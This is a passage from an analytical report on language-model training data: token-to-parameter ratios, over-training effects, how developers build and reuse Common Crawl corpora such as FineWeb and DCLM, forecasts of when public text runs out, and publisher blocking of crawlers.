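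Developers often train models of very different sizes on about the same amount of text. The compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B implies about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter, close to the total for the 8-billion-parameter model. The 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's annex was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. A developer can reuse the corpus it assembled for its largest model to train smaller ones, so the demand for text depends mostly on the largest corpus a developer assembles. The ratio for a small model may reflect convenience as much as calculation.

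In *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, an account of data preparation for the open-source project Marin, Held (2026) puts the training data for recent open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) at 15 to 40 trillion tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish token counts for their leading models, so the public figures cover mainly open-weight developers, and the largest training runs may have used more text than any figure here.

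### Tokens per parameter in mixture-of-experts models

Many recent open-weight models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. Motif 3, a model from the South Korean company Motif Technologies, uses eight of the 384 available experts in each of these layers for each token (*Motif 3*, 2026). The parameters that a model uses on one token are called its active parameters. Their number determines most of the compute, while the total number of parameters determines how much memory the model takes up.

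A ratio of tokens to parameters can therefore mean two things. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 1.6 trillion parameters for its larger model, V4-Pro, of which 49 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. That is about 21 tokens per parameter if all parameters count, almost exactly the Chinchilla ratio, but about 670 if only the active ones do. Other recent models show similar gaps:

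| Model | Training tokens | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | 671 billion | 37 billion | 22 | 400 |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 17 trillion | 400 billion | 13 billion | 43 | 1,300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 21 | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 32 trillion | 284 billion | 13 billion | 113 | 2,500 |
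| Motif 3 (2026) | 12.5 trillion | 314 billion | 13.2 billion | 40 | 950 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 45 trillion | 552 billion | 16 billion | 82 | 2,800 |

The figures for DeepSeek-V3 come from a review, *LLMs4All* (2025), and the rest from the developers. Token counts can include more than text collected from people. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that model's 45 trillion tokens include images as well as text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the company preparing the model's data used other models to generate more than 8 trillion tokens of it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters when writing but only 8 billion when reading a prompt, and its parameter total excludes another 196 billion in a separate memory component.

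Neither ratio alone shows whether a mixture-of-experts model is over-trained, because the figure of 20 comes from models that use all their parameters on every token. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments at the Chinese company Tencent, includes both total and active parameters in its law and finds that the best share of active parameters shrinks as models grow. The active count matters more for the inference-cost argument because it determines most of the compute per token.

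These designs also increase the demand for text. By the 6ND rule, which counts only active parameters, V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train. That is a quarter of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, although V4-Pro was trained on twice as many tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that as a model uses a smaller share of its experts, the best number of active parameters falls at every compute budget. Fewer active parameters mean fewer operations per token, so a developer who switches to this design can train on more text with the same compute budget.

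### Models that are harder to fine-tune

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset, for example of instructions and good responses. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, using the same instructions for each. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on several standard tests, roughly level with a copy trained on half as much text.

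To find out why, they trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of C4 and added random noise to the finished parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so at some point the extra damage can outweigh the benefit of more pretraining. Smaller changes reduce the damage but also limit how much the model learns from fine-tuning.

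Springer and colleagues did not see the problem in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is limited reassurance, because the problem appeared in the smaller model at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and the larger one had reached only about 430. Nobody has shown that the problem depends on this ratio, but if it does, it would appear in a 7-billion-parameter model at around 17 trillion tokens.

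In a reply, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), Rofin, Varre and Flammarion attribute much of the problem to the usual decline in the learning rate during pretraining, rather than to the number of tokens alone. They argue that this decline leaves the model's predictions more sensitive to small changes in its parameters. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, this sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when it fell. The loss of general ability after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They recommend fine-tuning with the lowest learning rate that still works and limiting sensitivity during pretraining. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that the second measure helps.

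The two accounts are hard to separate. In their small experiments, Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, and the longer runs were nonetheless more fragile. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates. Rofin and colleagues worked mostly with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and say that their evidence does not prove causation. In Roberts and colleagues' experiments, over-trained models were still the better choice after fine-tuning, though all the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

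Researchers have had a similar disagreement about quantization, which means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) finds that quantizing a finished model raises its loss by an amount that grows with the number of training tokens and shrinks with model size. Beyond some point, more pretraining therefore makes the quantized model worse. This matters because developers both over-train and quantize models to cut running costs. However, *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that in SmolLM3 the damage from quantization stayed roughly constant through 11 trillion tokens at a steady learning rate and rose sharply only when the rate fell. It adds that the learning rate may not be the direct cause.

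## Why developers combine and reuse web corpora (from 2023)

DeepMind's 2022 result left developers short of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model the size of GPT-3 needs 3.5 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as the largest public English datasets then held. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, faced this shortage when building the dataset for Falcon, a family of models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They wanted enough text for models of 40 to 200 billion parameters. Each collection of books or papers needs its own processing and yields limited text, whereas one program can extract trillions of tokens from Common Crawl. They therefore used Common Crawl and avoided labor-intensive curation.

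Other developers face the same incentives. Under scaling laws, models improve with more unique tokens, and few sources contain trillions of them. Common Crawl does, it is free, and copying it doesn't deplete it. Developers who follow these incentives will end up using the same archive without coordinating. If they also tune their filters on the same benchmarks, they may keep many of the same pages. There is strong evidence that developers share an archive, but weaker evidence that they keep the same pages. For small training runs, the convenience of a finished dataset explains the reuse of web text better than the need for more tokens does.

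### What a second dataset is worth

In DeepMind's formula for the loss, the amount of text affects only the data term, B / D^β. Suppose a developer has U unique tokens and adds a second dataset of the same size. If a fraction s of each dataset is also in the other, the combined set contains (2 − s)U unique tokens. For a model that reads each of them once, combining the datasets multiplies the data term by:

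(2 − s)^−β

Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit gives a data exponent of about 0.37, which leads to these gains:

| Share of each dataset that is also in the other | Unique tokens after combining | Reduction in the data term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 U | 23% |
| 10% | 1.9 U | 21% |
| 50% | 1.5 U | 14% |
| 90% | 1.1 U | 3% |

The refitted data term is only about 0.08 at 1 trillion tokens, so adding a second trillion with no overlap lowers the loss by about 0.02. That gain is small in absolute terms, but under the same law, the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 0.03.

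The calculation assumes that the two datasets are equally good and that the developer can afford the longer training run. If the planned run uses fewer tokens than the first dataset contains, adding the second makes the training data more varied but doesn't increase the number of tokens used in training.

By this formula, adding a small source has almost no effect. Adding the 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia in GPT-3's collection to a trillion tokens of web text cuts the data term by about 0.1%, so developers who include Wikipedia must do so for its quality.

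Some specialized datasets are selected from Common Crawl. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) describe two such collections of mathematical web pages: OpenWebMath, with 12 billion tokens, and their own FineMath, with up to 54 billion. A developer who adds a mathematics dataset to a web corpus may therefore add some pages the corpus already contains.

### Four corpora that made reuse easy

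Penedo and colleagues built RefinedWeb by filtering and deduplicating Common Crawl more strictly than earlier teams had, removing nearly 90% of the documents. Models trained on RefinedWeb alone outperformed public models trained on the Pile with the same compute, although developers had generally believed that a good model also needed books, papers and other curated text. The team left out Wikipedia and other popular curated sources so that developers could add them separately without duplicating text.

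The finished corpus had 5 trillion tokens, of which the team published 600 billion. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a training mix of 3.5 trillion tokens, 84% of them from the web. Outside researchers used the 600 billion published tokens, and both Porian and colleagues and Gadre and colleagues did so in their scaling experiments.

FineWeb was much larger, and its makers explained in detail how they chose each filter. Guilherme Penedo, the first author of the RefinedWeb paper, also led this project, at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team extracted 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots and trained more than 70 small models to compare ways of processing the text.

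FineWeb's developers were surprised that removing near copies across all 96 snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens, hardly improved the models. Removing them only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and worked better. To find out why, the team examined a 2013 snapshot. The 10% of its text that survived the stricter deduplication was worse than the 90% that was removed, and contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Pages that reappeared in other crawls were apparently better on average than pages that didn't. The team therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately, so the same page can appear in the corpus many times.

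FineWeb-Edu is a 1.3-trillion-token subset of FineWeb, chosen for educational value. Meta's Llama 3 rated 460,000 pages on a scale from 0 to 5, and a small classifier trained on those ratings scored the rest. A model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for a model trained on the same number of tokens from FineWeb.

DataComp for Language Models (DCLM) is both a source of text and a testbed for comparing filters. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues from 23 institutions published 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered text from Common Crawl snapshots made before 2023. They included a fixed training recipe and 53 tests so that anyone could filter the text in a new way, train a standard model on the result and compare that model with others.

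DataComp-LM reports 416 experiments, in which a simple classifier was the best filter for web pages. It was trained to recognize pages that resembled instructions with answers, or popular posts from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms. Keeping the 10% of documents it scored highest produced DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on this corpus scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

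The chip company Nvidia built Nemotron-CC because its researchers thought FineWeb-Edu and DCLM discarded too much for long training runs. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, scored each page with three classifiers and used the highest of the three scores. They also stopped applying hand-written rules to high-scoring pages, because the rules had been removing 18% of the best text. They deduplicated across 99 snapshots and added 1.9 trillion tokens of web text rewritten by a language model. Their estimates show how much repetition the other two corpora contain:

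| Corpus | Total tokens | Estimated unique tokens from web pages |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion |

By these figures, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 15 passes over the unique text in DCLM-Baseline, but only about 3.4 over the web text in Nemotron-CC.

The extra text made no difference in short runs. After a trillion training tokens, Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter models scored 53.0% on MMLU with Nemotron-CC and 53.4% with DCLM-Baseline. Su and colleagues then trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. That model scored 70.3% on MMLU, against 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, though its average over ten tests was only half a point higher. The two models' training differed in more than the number of unique web tokens, so the comparison doesn't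 isolate the effect of the additional text.

### Does combining corpora help?

Ben Allal and colleagues, also at Hugging Face, combined FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline for SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens. They first trained test models on 350 billion tokens from each corpus and from two mixtures:

| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-Baseline | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM | 40% FineWeb-Edu, 60% DCLM |
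|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 36.5 |
| ARC (school science questions) | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
| Average of all six tests | 51.6 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.0 |

They chose the first mixture, which scores close to the better corpus on most tests. Its average score is only about half a point higher than that of either corpus alone, and the other mixture does worse than both. Mixing these two corpora improved results only slightly at a fixed number of training tokens.

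The combined corpora also contained more text, 5.1 trillion tokens in all. According to the data law, going from DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens to 5.1 trillion should cut the data term by about 10%. But Nvidia estimates that unique tokens increase only from 1.0 trillion to at most 1.2 trillion, which would cut the data term by no more than 7%.

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, found a clearer benefit from variety. They trained eight models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens each, seven on a single web corpus and one on an equal mixture of all seven. On text from each corpus, the model trained only on that corpus did best, and the mixture model came second. On text from outside the seven corpora, the mixture model did best. Its loss was about 0.04 lower than that of the best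 single-corpus model on Wikipedia articles, and about 0.02 lower on a broad collection that included code and social media. The benefit may differ for larger models.

Mixing can also make a model worse. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text in several corpora with Wikipedia, books, papers, code and answers from Stack Exchange. On their main score, where random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100, this raised C4 from 23.7 to 25.9 and RefinedWeb from 25.1 to 26.5, but lowered DCLM-Baseline from 31.1 to 29.9. The number of training tokens stayed the same, so the added text could raise the score only if it was more useful than the text it replaced. It was less useful for DCLM-Baseline, the best-filtered corpus, which shows how much the worked example depends on equal quality.

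### Reuse when tokens are not scarce

Many developers reuse these corpora for runs that don't need trillions of tokens. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training mix of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. DCLM-Baseline alone has more than enough unique text for this mix, but the developers combined it with FineWeb-Edu. They relied on the corpora's existing filtering, added three simple filters, and did not check for near-duplicates between the two. Convenience, and perhaps a wish for variety, explains this choice better than a shortage of tokens.

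The developers of Dicta-LM, a family of Hebrew models, made English a quarter of their training text so that the models would not lose skills learned in that language. According to *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), the English text for their 24-billion-parameter model was half Nemotron-CC and half FineWeb-Edu. For a smaller model they used an older corpus, SlimPajama, because Nvidia had not yet released its data.

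*NeoMME* (2026) lists 58 text datasets for a model that handles both text and images, including FineWeb-Edu, a newer version of Nemotron-CC, and a collection of PDF documents from Hugging Face. *EngGPT2* (2026) used text in five European languages from FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus made from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Datasets that are listed separately can come from the same source. *UltraX* (2026), a study of ways to clean training text, used samples from five web corpora, including FineWeb and a filtered subset of FineWeb.

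A developer who downloads an existing corpus avoids repeating the large amount of work that went into making it. FineWeb's experiments took an estimated 80,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, about as much computing as training the largest standard DCLM model 11 times. Scoring the text for FineWeb-Edu took another 6,000 GPU-hours.

Downloading a dataset doesn't leave less of it for anyone else. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) contrasts this with the classic problem of a shared pasture, where every additional animal leaves less grass for the others. But someone has to curate, document and host a dataset, and their time and money are limited. If everyone only copies the dataset, the existing text remains available but nobody maintains or improves it.

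### Do the filters pick the same pages?

Developers who filter the same archive may make similar choices partly because they use many of the same benchmarks and borrow one another's tools. FineWeb's developers chose filters by testing small models on eight benchmarks, and Nvidia evaluated Nemotron-CC on those eight and one more. FineWeb and DCLM both use filtering rules from RefinedWeb, FineWeb also uses most of C4's, and one of Nemotron-CC's three classifiers came from DCLM.

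Two of the best-known quality classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's, select mostly different pages. Su and colleagues applied both to a Common Crawl snapshot from 2021. At least one classifier rated 11.4 million pages as high quality, but both gave that rating to only 10% of those pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier tends to select educational material, while DCLM's tends to select informative answers and explanations.

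The two classifiers still agree more often than they would by chance. DCLM's classifier also chose about 22% of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's chose. In a related test on 13 snapshots, DCLM's classifier selected about 11% of all the text, so unrelated classifiers would have agreed about half as often. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts pages and the second counts tokens, but it suggests that filters with similar goals have a weak tendency to choose the same pages. A developer who already had DCLM's selection from this snapshot would get 55% more pages by adding FineWeb-Edu's. If the pages were of equal length and quality, that would cut the data term by about 15%.

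Overlap also depends on how strict the filters are. If two developers each keep a fraction p of the archive and choose independently, then on average a fraction p of each dataset will also be in the other, so p replaces s in the worked example. If each keeps 10% of the archive, they share 10% of their text, and combining the datasets gives a 21% gain. If each keeps half, they share half, and the gain falls to 14%. In the data-selection study described earlier, larger compute budgets favored looser filtering. Demand for tokens can therefore increase overlap even when developers disagree about which pages are good.

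Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier to identify whether a single passage came from C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb, which all draw on the same archive. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With only C4 and FineWeb, it scored about 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%. Much of the difference between the corpora was in formatting. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, bullet points and similar features, the classifier's score on the two-corpus test fell to 72%. Two programs can extract the same page in recognizably different ways, so a high score does not show that the corpora contain different pages.

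### Sharing by agreement

Developers may download the same corpus independently, or they may enter a formal data-sharing agreement that settles in advance who will supply what and on which terms. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* and found examples of both.

AI Singapore and Google Research jointly collect and transcribe speech in Southeast Asian languages. Meta works with suppliers in India to improve Llama's coverage of Indian languages. The National Library of Norway shares restricted texts with some universities for research. The partners in each arrangement offer each other different things, and none are direct rivals exchanging general training text. For general text, a developer at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence named Common Crawl and the Pile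 as its two main sources.

The developers had many reasons to collaborate. Some wanted wider access to AI or better coverage of neglected languages. Others wanted to compete with large companies by pooling resources, to gain recognition or to attract staff. Researchers also valued reproducible work, and two publicly funded organizations thought it fair to give taxpayers something back.

Curated data was harder to share because of copyright and cost. A developer at the National Library of Norway said that "nobody wants to do the data work", and that organizations which have paid for such work often keep the results to themselves. Linåker and colleagues conclude that developers take more data from the open ecosystem than they contribute to it. The researchers deliberately chose projects known for open collaboration, so other developers are probably more reluctant to share.

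The worked example helps to explain the imbalance. Suppose two rivals have private datasets of equal size and quality that don't overlap. If they exchange datasets, each cuts its data term by 23% and neither gains an advantage. If only one publishes its dataset, the rival still gets the 23% reduction, but the publisher's own model doesn't improve. A developer that cares mainly about its lead will therefore share only if its rival also commits to sharing. Publishing a filtered version of Common Crawl gives away less, because a rival could make something similar from the same archive.

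### Data that no rival has

Competition gives developers a reason to look for text outside the common archive. The FineWeb paper reports that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, and that companies often treat their data curation methods as trade secrets. Running a large crawler takes considerable money and expertise, so it is mainly an option for large companies.

Hall (2026) writes in *There is no posttraining data commons* that the largest developers seem to have moved to custom crawlers, while open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron still get most of their pretraining data from public collections. A private crawler can reach pages that Common Crawl has missed, but both crawl the same public web, so their results may still overlap heavily. Outsiders can't measure the overlap while the companies keep their data secret.

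Licensed archives give a developer an advantage only if rivals can't license them too. Google and OpenAI both signed agreements with Reddit in 2024, so neither gained exclusive access to its posts. Text from a company's own users is harder for others to get. Meta, for example, has trained AI models on public posts from Facebook, which blocks Common Crawl's crawler.

Most exclusive archives would hardly be worth acquiring for their size alone. Adding 100 billion tokens to a corpus of 10 trillion cuts the data term by only about 0.4%. A developer that pays a high price for such an archive must expect benefits that the formula doesn't measure, such as better writing, more recent information or knowledge of a particular field. For most developers, these archives can supplement public web text but are too small to replace it.

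### A public data trust

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose that a public institution control commercial access to this shared text. They argue that scaling laws have encouraged companies to take more and more of what people have written and made online, while those people have no say in how it is used and no share of the profits. One person can't bargain with a developer, because withholding a few documents makes no noticeable difference to a model.

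One proposal is a national data trust that would crawl the web and license the collection to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. The money could support the people whose work the models depend on, for example through grants to artists. Canada already does something similar with a levy on sales of cassettes and CDs. The trust would also check that participating developers had trained only on its data.

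A developer that can crawl the web for free has little reason to pay for the same pages, so Chan and colleagues suggest a mix of regulation and positive incentives. They acknowledge that the plan would need substantial political will. They also consider whether machine-generated training data could make human text less important, which would weaken the trust's bargaining position.

The proposal addresses who profits from shared text, not how similar models become. If it worked as intended, it would probably increase the overlap between commercial models, because their developers would all draw on one official collection.

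### No common pool of tasks

Hall argues that developers have no comparable resource for post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. Pretraining uses documents, which people had already published in huge numbers for other purposes. Much of post-training now uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Each task needs a starting situation, a goal, a set of tools and a way to grade the result, and people rarely record all four.

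Software comes closest, because programmers save old versions of their code, describe the problems they want to fix, and write tests. Even there, most of the material is unusable. SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, started with more than 90,000 proposed changes to 12 software projects and ended up with 2,294 tasks, about 2.5%. OpenAI later hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 of these tasks. They flagged more than two thirds as flawed, and OpenAI published a selection of 500. A further audit found faults in about a sixth of those 500.

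Hall works on open models and has an interest in persuading others to build a shared collection of tasks. Still, the SWE-bench figures support the claim that each task takes far more work than a web page. A developer that has paid for good tasks also has more reason to keep them private than to keep a filtered copy of Common Crawl private. Two models can therefore train on many of the same web pages and then on quite different tasks.

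## How much public text remains and who may collect it (from 2024)

The stock of web text that developers share is large but finite. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI have twice forecast when training sets will grow as large as that stock. In 2022 they expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Their June 2024 revision gave a range of 2026 to 2032, with a median of 2028. December 2026 falls just inside that range, so a first check is possible.

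### Estimating the stock

Villalobos and colleagues started with the indexed web, meaning the pages that a search engine lists. They estimated its size in tokens as:

S = N × B × T × (1 + g)^y

N is the number of pages, B the bytes of plain text on an average page, T the number of tokens per byte, g the yearly growth rate and y the number of years since 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages with some 7,000 bytes of text each, and counted one token for every four bytes. These central values multiply to about 440 trillion tokens. All of them are uncertain, and a simulation that took this into account gave a somewhat higher median:

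| Stock | Median estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion tokens | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion tokens | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web | 3,100 trillion tokens | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |

The growth rate was hard to estimate. Google's index seemed to have stayed about the same size for a decade, although people constantly publish new pages. Villalobos and colleagues settled on a range of 0 to 10% a year.

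The estimate for the whole web is based instead on the number of internet users and the amount each one writes. It implies that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024 alone. Much of the web's text is on social media platforms and in messaging apps, which hold roughly a quadrillion tokens each. Training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, and competing companies control the platforms. Even if a developer could use all of this text, it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. The forecast therefore uses the indexed web.

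Villalobos and colleagues adjusted the size of the indexed web for quality and repetition to estimate what they called the effective stock. Based on earlier filtering experiments, they judged that developers could use 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to their models. They also assumed that repetition multiplies the stock by three to five, since a model can benefit from training on the same text more than once. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is good enough, about 100 trillion remain, and repetition raises the effective stock to 300 to 500 trillion. Their summary of the paper gives a central estimate of 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

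The same two adjustments explain why the forecast moved by four years between versions. In 2022 the team assumed that good training text was about half scraped web pages and half curated material such as books and papers, and counted only about 10 trillion tokens of it. RefinedWeb then showed that well-filtered web pages could work better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can be trained on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five. The date depends heavily on what text researchers consider usable, so it could move again if their opinion changes.

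### When training sets would catch up

To project demand for training data, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Training sets had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.0. At that rate, the largest training set would grow from around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 330 trillion in 2028.

A second projection estimates dataset size from the compute expected for the largest training run each year. At 20 tokens per parameter, this gives D = √(20C/6), where D is the number of tokens and C is the number of operations. This projection matches the first until around 2030 and then slows, because chips, electricity and money limit the growth of compute. The final forecast gives both projections equal weight. In the median case, demand meets supply in 2028 at about 400 trillion tokens, with a training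 run of 5 × 10^28 operations, about 1,300 times the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

Over-training brings the date forward. With five times as many tokens per parameter, a run with the same compute needs about 2.2 (√5) times as much text, and the median date moves to 2027. With 100 times as many tokens per parameter, developers would have used the full stock by 2025.

A developer that had used the whole stock could still make progress for a while by keeping the text fixed and adding parameters. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this is worth up to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. By then, more text would also lower the loss only slightly under the refitted Chinchilla law. The law's data term is 0.01 at 300 trillion tokens, compared with 0.08 at 1 trillion, though this extends the law far beyond any experiment.

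Hiring 10 million people to type new text at 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### The forecast in December 2026

At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, 10 trillion tokens become about 58 trillion after two years. The low and high ends of the interval for the growth rate would give 35 trillion and 91 trillion for 2026. The largest disclosed count from the earlier section, 45 trillion for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, is within this range but below the central estimate of 58 trillion.

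Disclosed token counts were above the trend at first. Meta had already used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024, and the European Commission's 2025 annex lists 36 trillion, compared with a trend value of 24 trillion. But growth from 15 trillion to 45 trillion in two years is only about 1.7 times a year. Three counts are too few to establish a slowdown, but the 45 trillion tokens also include images, so text alone has grown even more slowly.

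The effective stock already allows for repetition, so it can be compared with these counts of training tokens. Even 45 trillion tokens is only 15% of the 300 trillion in the stock, so no developer is publicly known to have come close to using all of it as of 2026. If the largest run grew 2.4 times a year from here, it would reach 300 trillion tokens in early 2029. At 1.7 times a year, it would do so in 2030.

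OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their training sets, which leaves a large gap in this check. Villalobos and colleagues had to infer the sizes of the training sets for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra from estimates of compute. Assuming 5 × 10^25 operations and 20 tokens per parameter, they got about 13 trillion tokens. For a run ten times larger, the same method gives 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter and 91 trillion at 100. An outsider who knew the exact compute for such a model but not the ratio could not tell whether its training set was below the trend or well above it.

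A second-hand account suggests that a closed developer has already faced a shortage of data. In *GenAI running on empty*, an article on the website of the software company SAP, Villalobos recalled a podcast in which OpenAI researchers said that fresh data had limited GPT-4.5 more than computing power had. A large stock of text could still remain, since a developer can run short of good text it is able to collect long before the world's supply runs out.

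The 2024 estimate is still the standard one. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, still quoted its figure of 300 trillion tokens in September 2026. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at more than 100 trillion tokens, in line with the earlier figure. In *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), Stan writes that the world's supply of good public text could run out within six years. Stan uses the late end of the range, 2032, and omits the median.

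The makeup of the web has changed more than the estimate has. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been rising by about eight percentage points a year, so it was around 16% a year earlier. Even if the web grew by 10% in that year, the top of Villalobos and colleagues' range, the number of pages without AI text would barely have changed. This calculation is rough because it counts pages instead of tokens and treats human-written pages edited with AI as having no human writing. Still, much of the web's recent growth may add nothing to the stock of human text.

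AI text appears on 11.6% of pages from the best-connected domains and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected. But the owners of some well-connected sites, such as the *Financial Times*, object to crawling.

### Text that exists and text that developers may use

The forecast counts text whether or not its owners allow anyone to train on it. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined permission by auditing the terms of service and robots.txt files of 14,000 web domains that supplied C4 and other training corpora. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, site owners used robots.txt to close off at least 5% of all tokens in C4, and at least 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

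How much text a developer loses depends on which of these rules it follows. With the corrected data exponent of about 0.37, losing 5% of a corpus raises the data term by about 2%, and losing 45% raises it by about 24%. Both figures assume that the lost text is of average quality, but the gap between 5% and 28% suggests that it is better than average.

Later counts show that blocking is concentrated in the news business. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found blocking on under 10% of popular websites in general, but eight in ten of the world's biggest news sites now block crawlers that collect AI training data, according to the British trade magazine Press Gazette. Common Crawl's crawler is one of the most blocked, Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*.

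A robots.txt file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites a report by the company TollBit that 30% of all web scrapes violate these instructions. To get a stronger legal basis, some publishers have begun to add contract terms to their sites that allow copying only for search, and they plan to bill AI companies that scrape anyway (Ponsford, 2026, *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*).

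Common Crawl's snapshots shrank by 17% between October 2025 and October 2026. Common Crawl gives no reason for the decline, but blocking is unlikely to be the direct cause. The crawler chooses from a list that Common Crawl put at over a trillion pages in 2025, so when some sites block it, it can fill its quota from others. Blocking therefore changes which pages enter the archive more than how many.

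Text with clear permission is much scarcer. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes 8 terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text, including 130,000 books from the Library of Congress. At four bytes per token, that is about 2 trillion tokens, or 1.5% of the estimate for Common Crawl. *The German Commons* (2025) contains 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, about half the amount collected before cleaning. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough to train a model of about 8 billion parameters. A developer using only such sources could train a useful model, but not at the scale of the largest current training runs.

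### The publishers' dispute with Common Crawl

Blocking Common Crawl's crawler stops it from collecting a publisher's new pages, but the older copies stay in the archive. The dispute is now mainly about those copies.

In September 2025 Common Crawl published an opt-out registry, a list of every legal request it had received from site owners asking it not to crawl their pages. It said many users of the archive did not know about these requests. The registry includes the BBC, *The Guardian*, Reuters and many others, and one entry from an American trade group covers more than 900 news sites.

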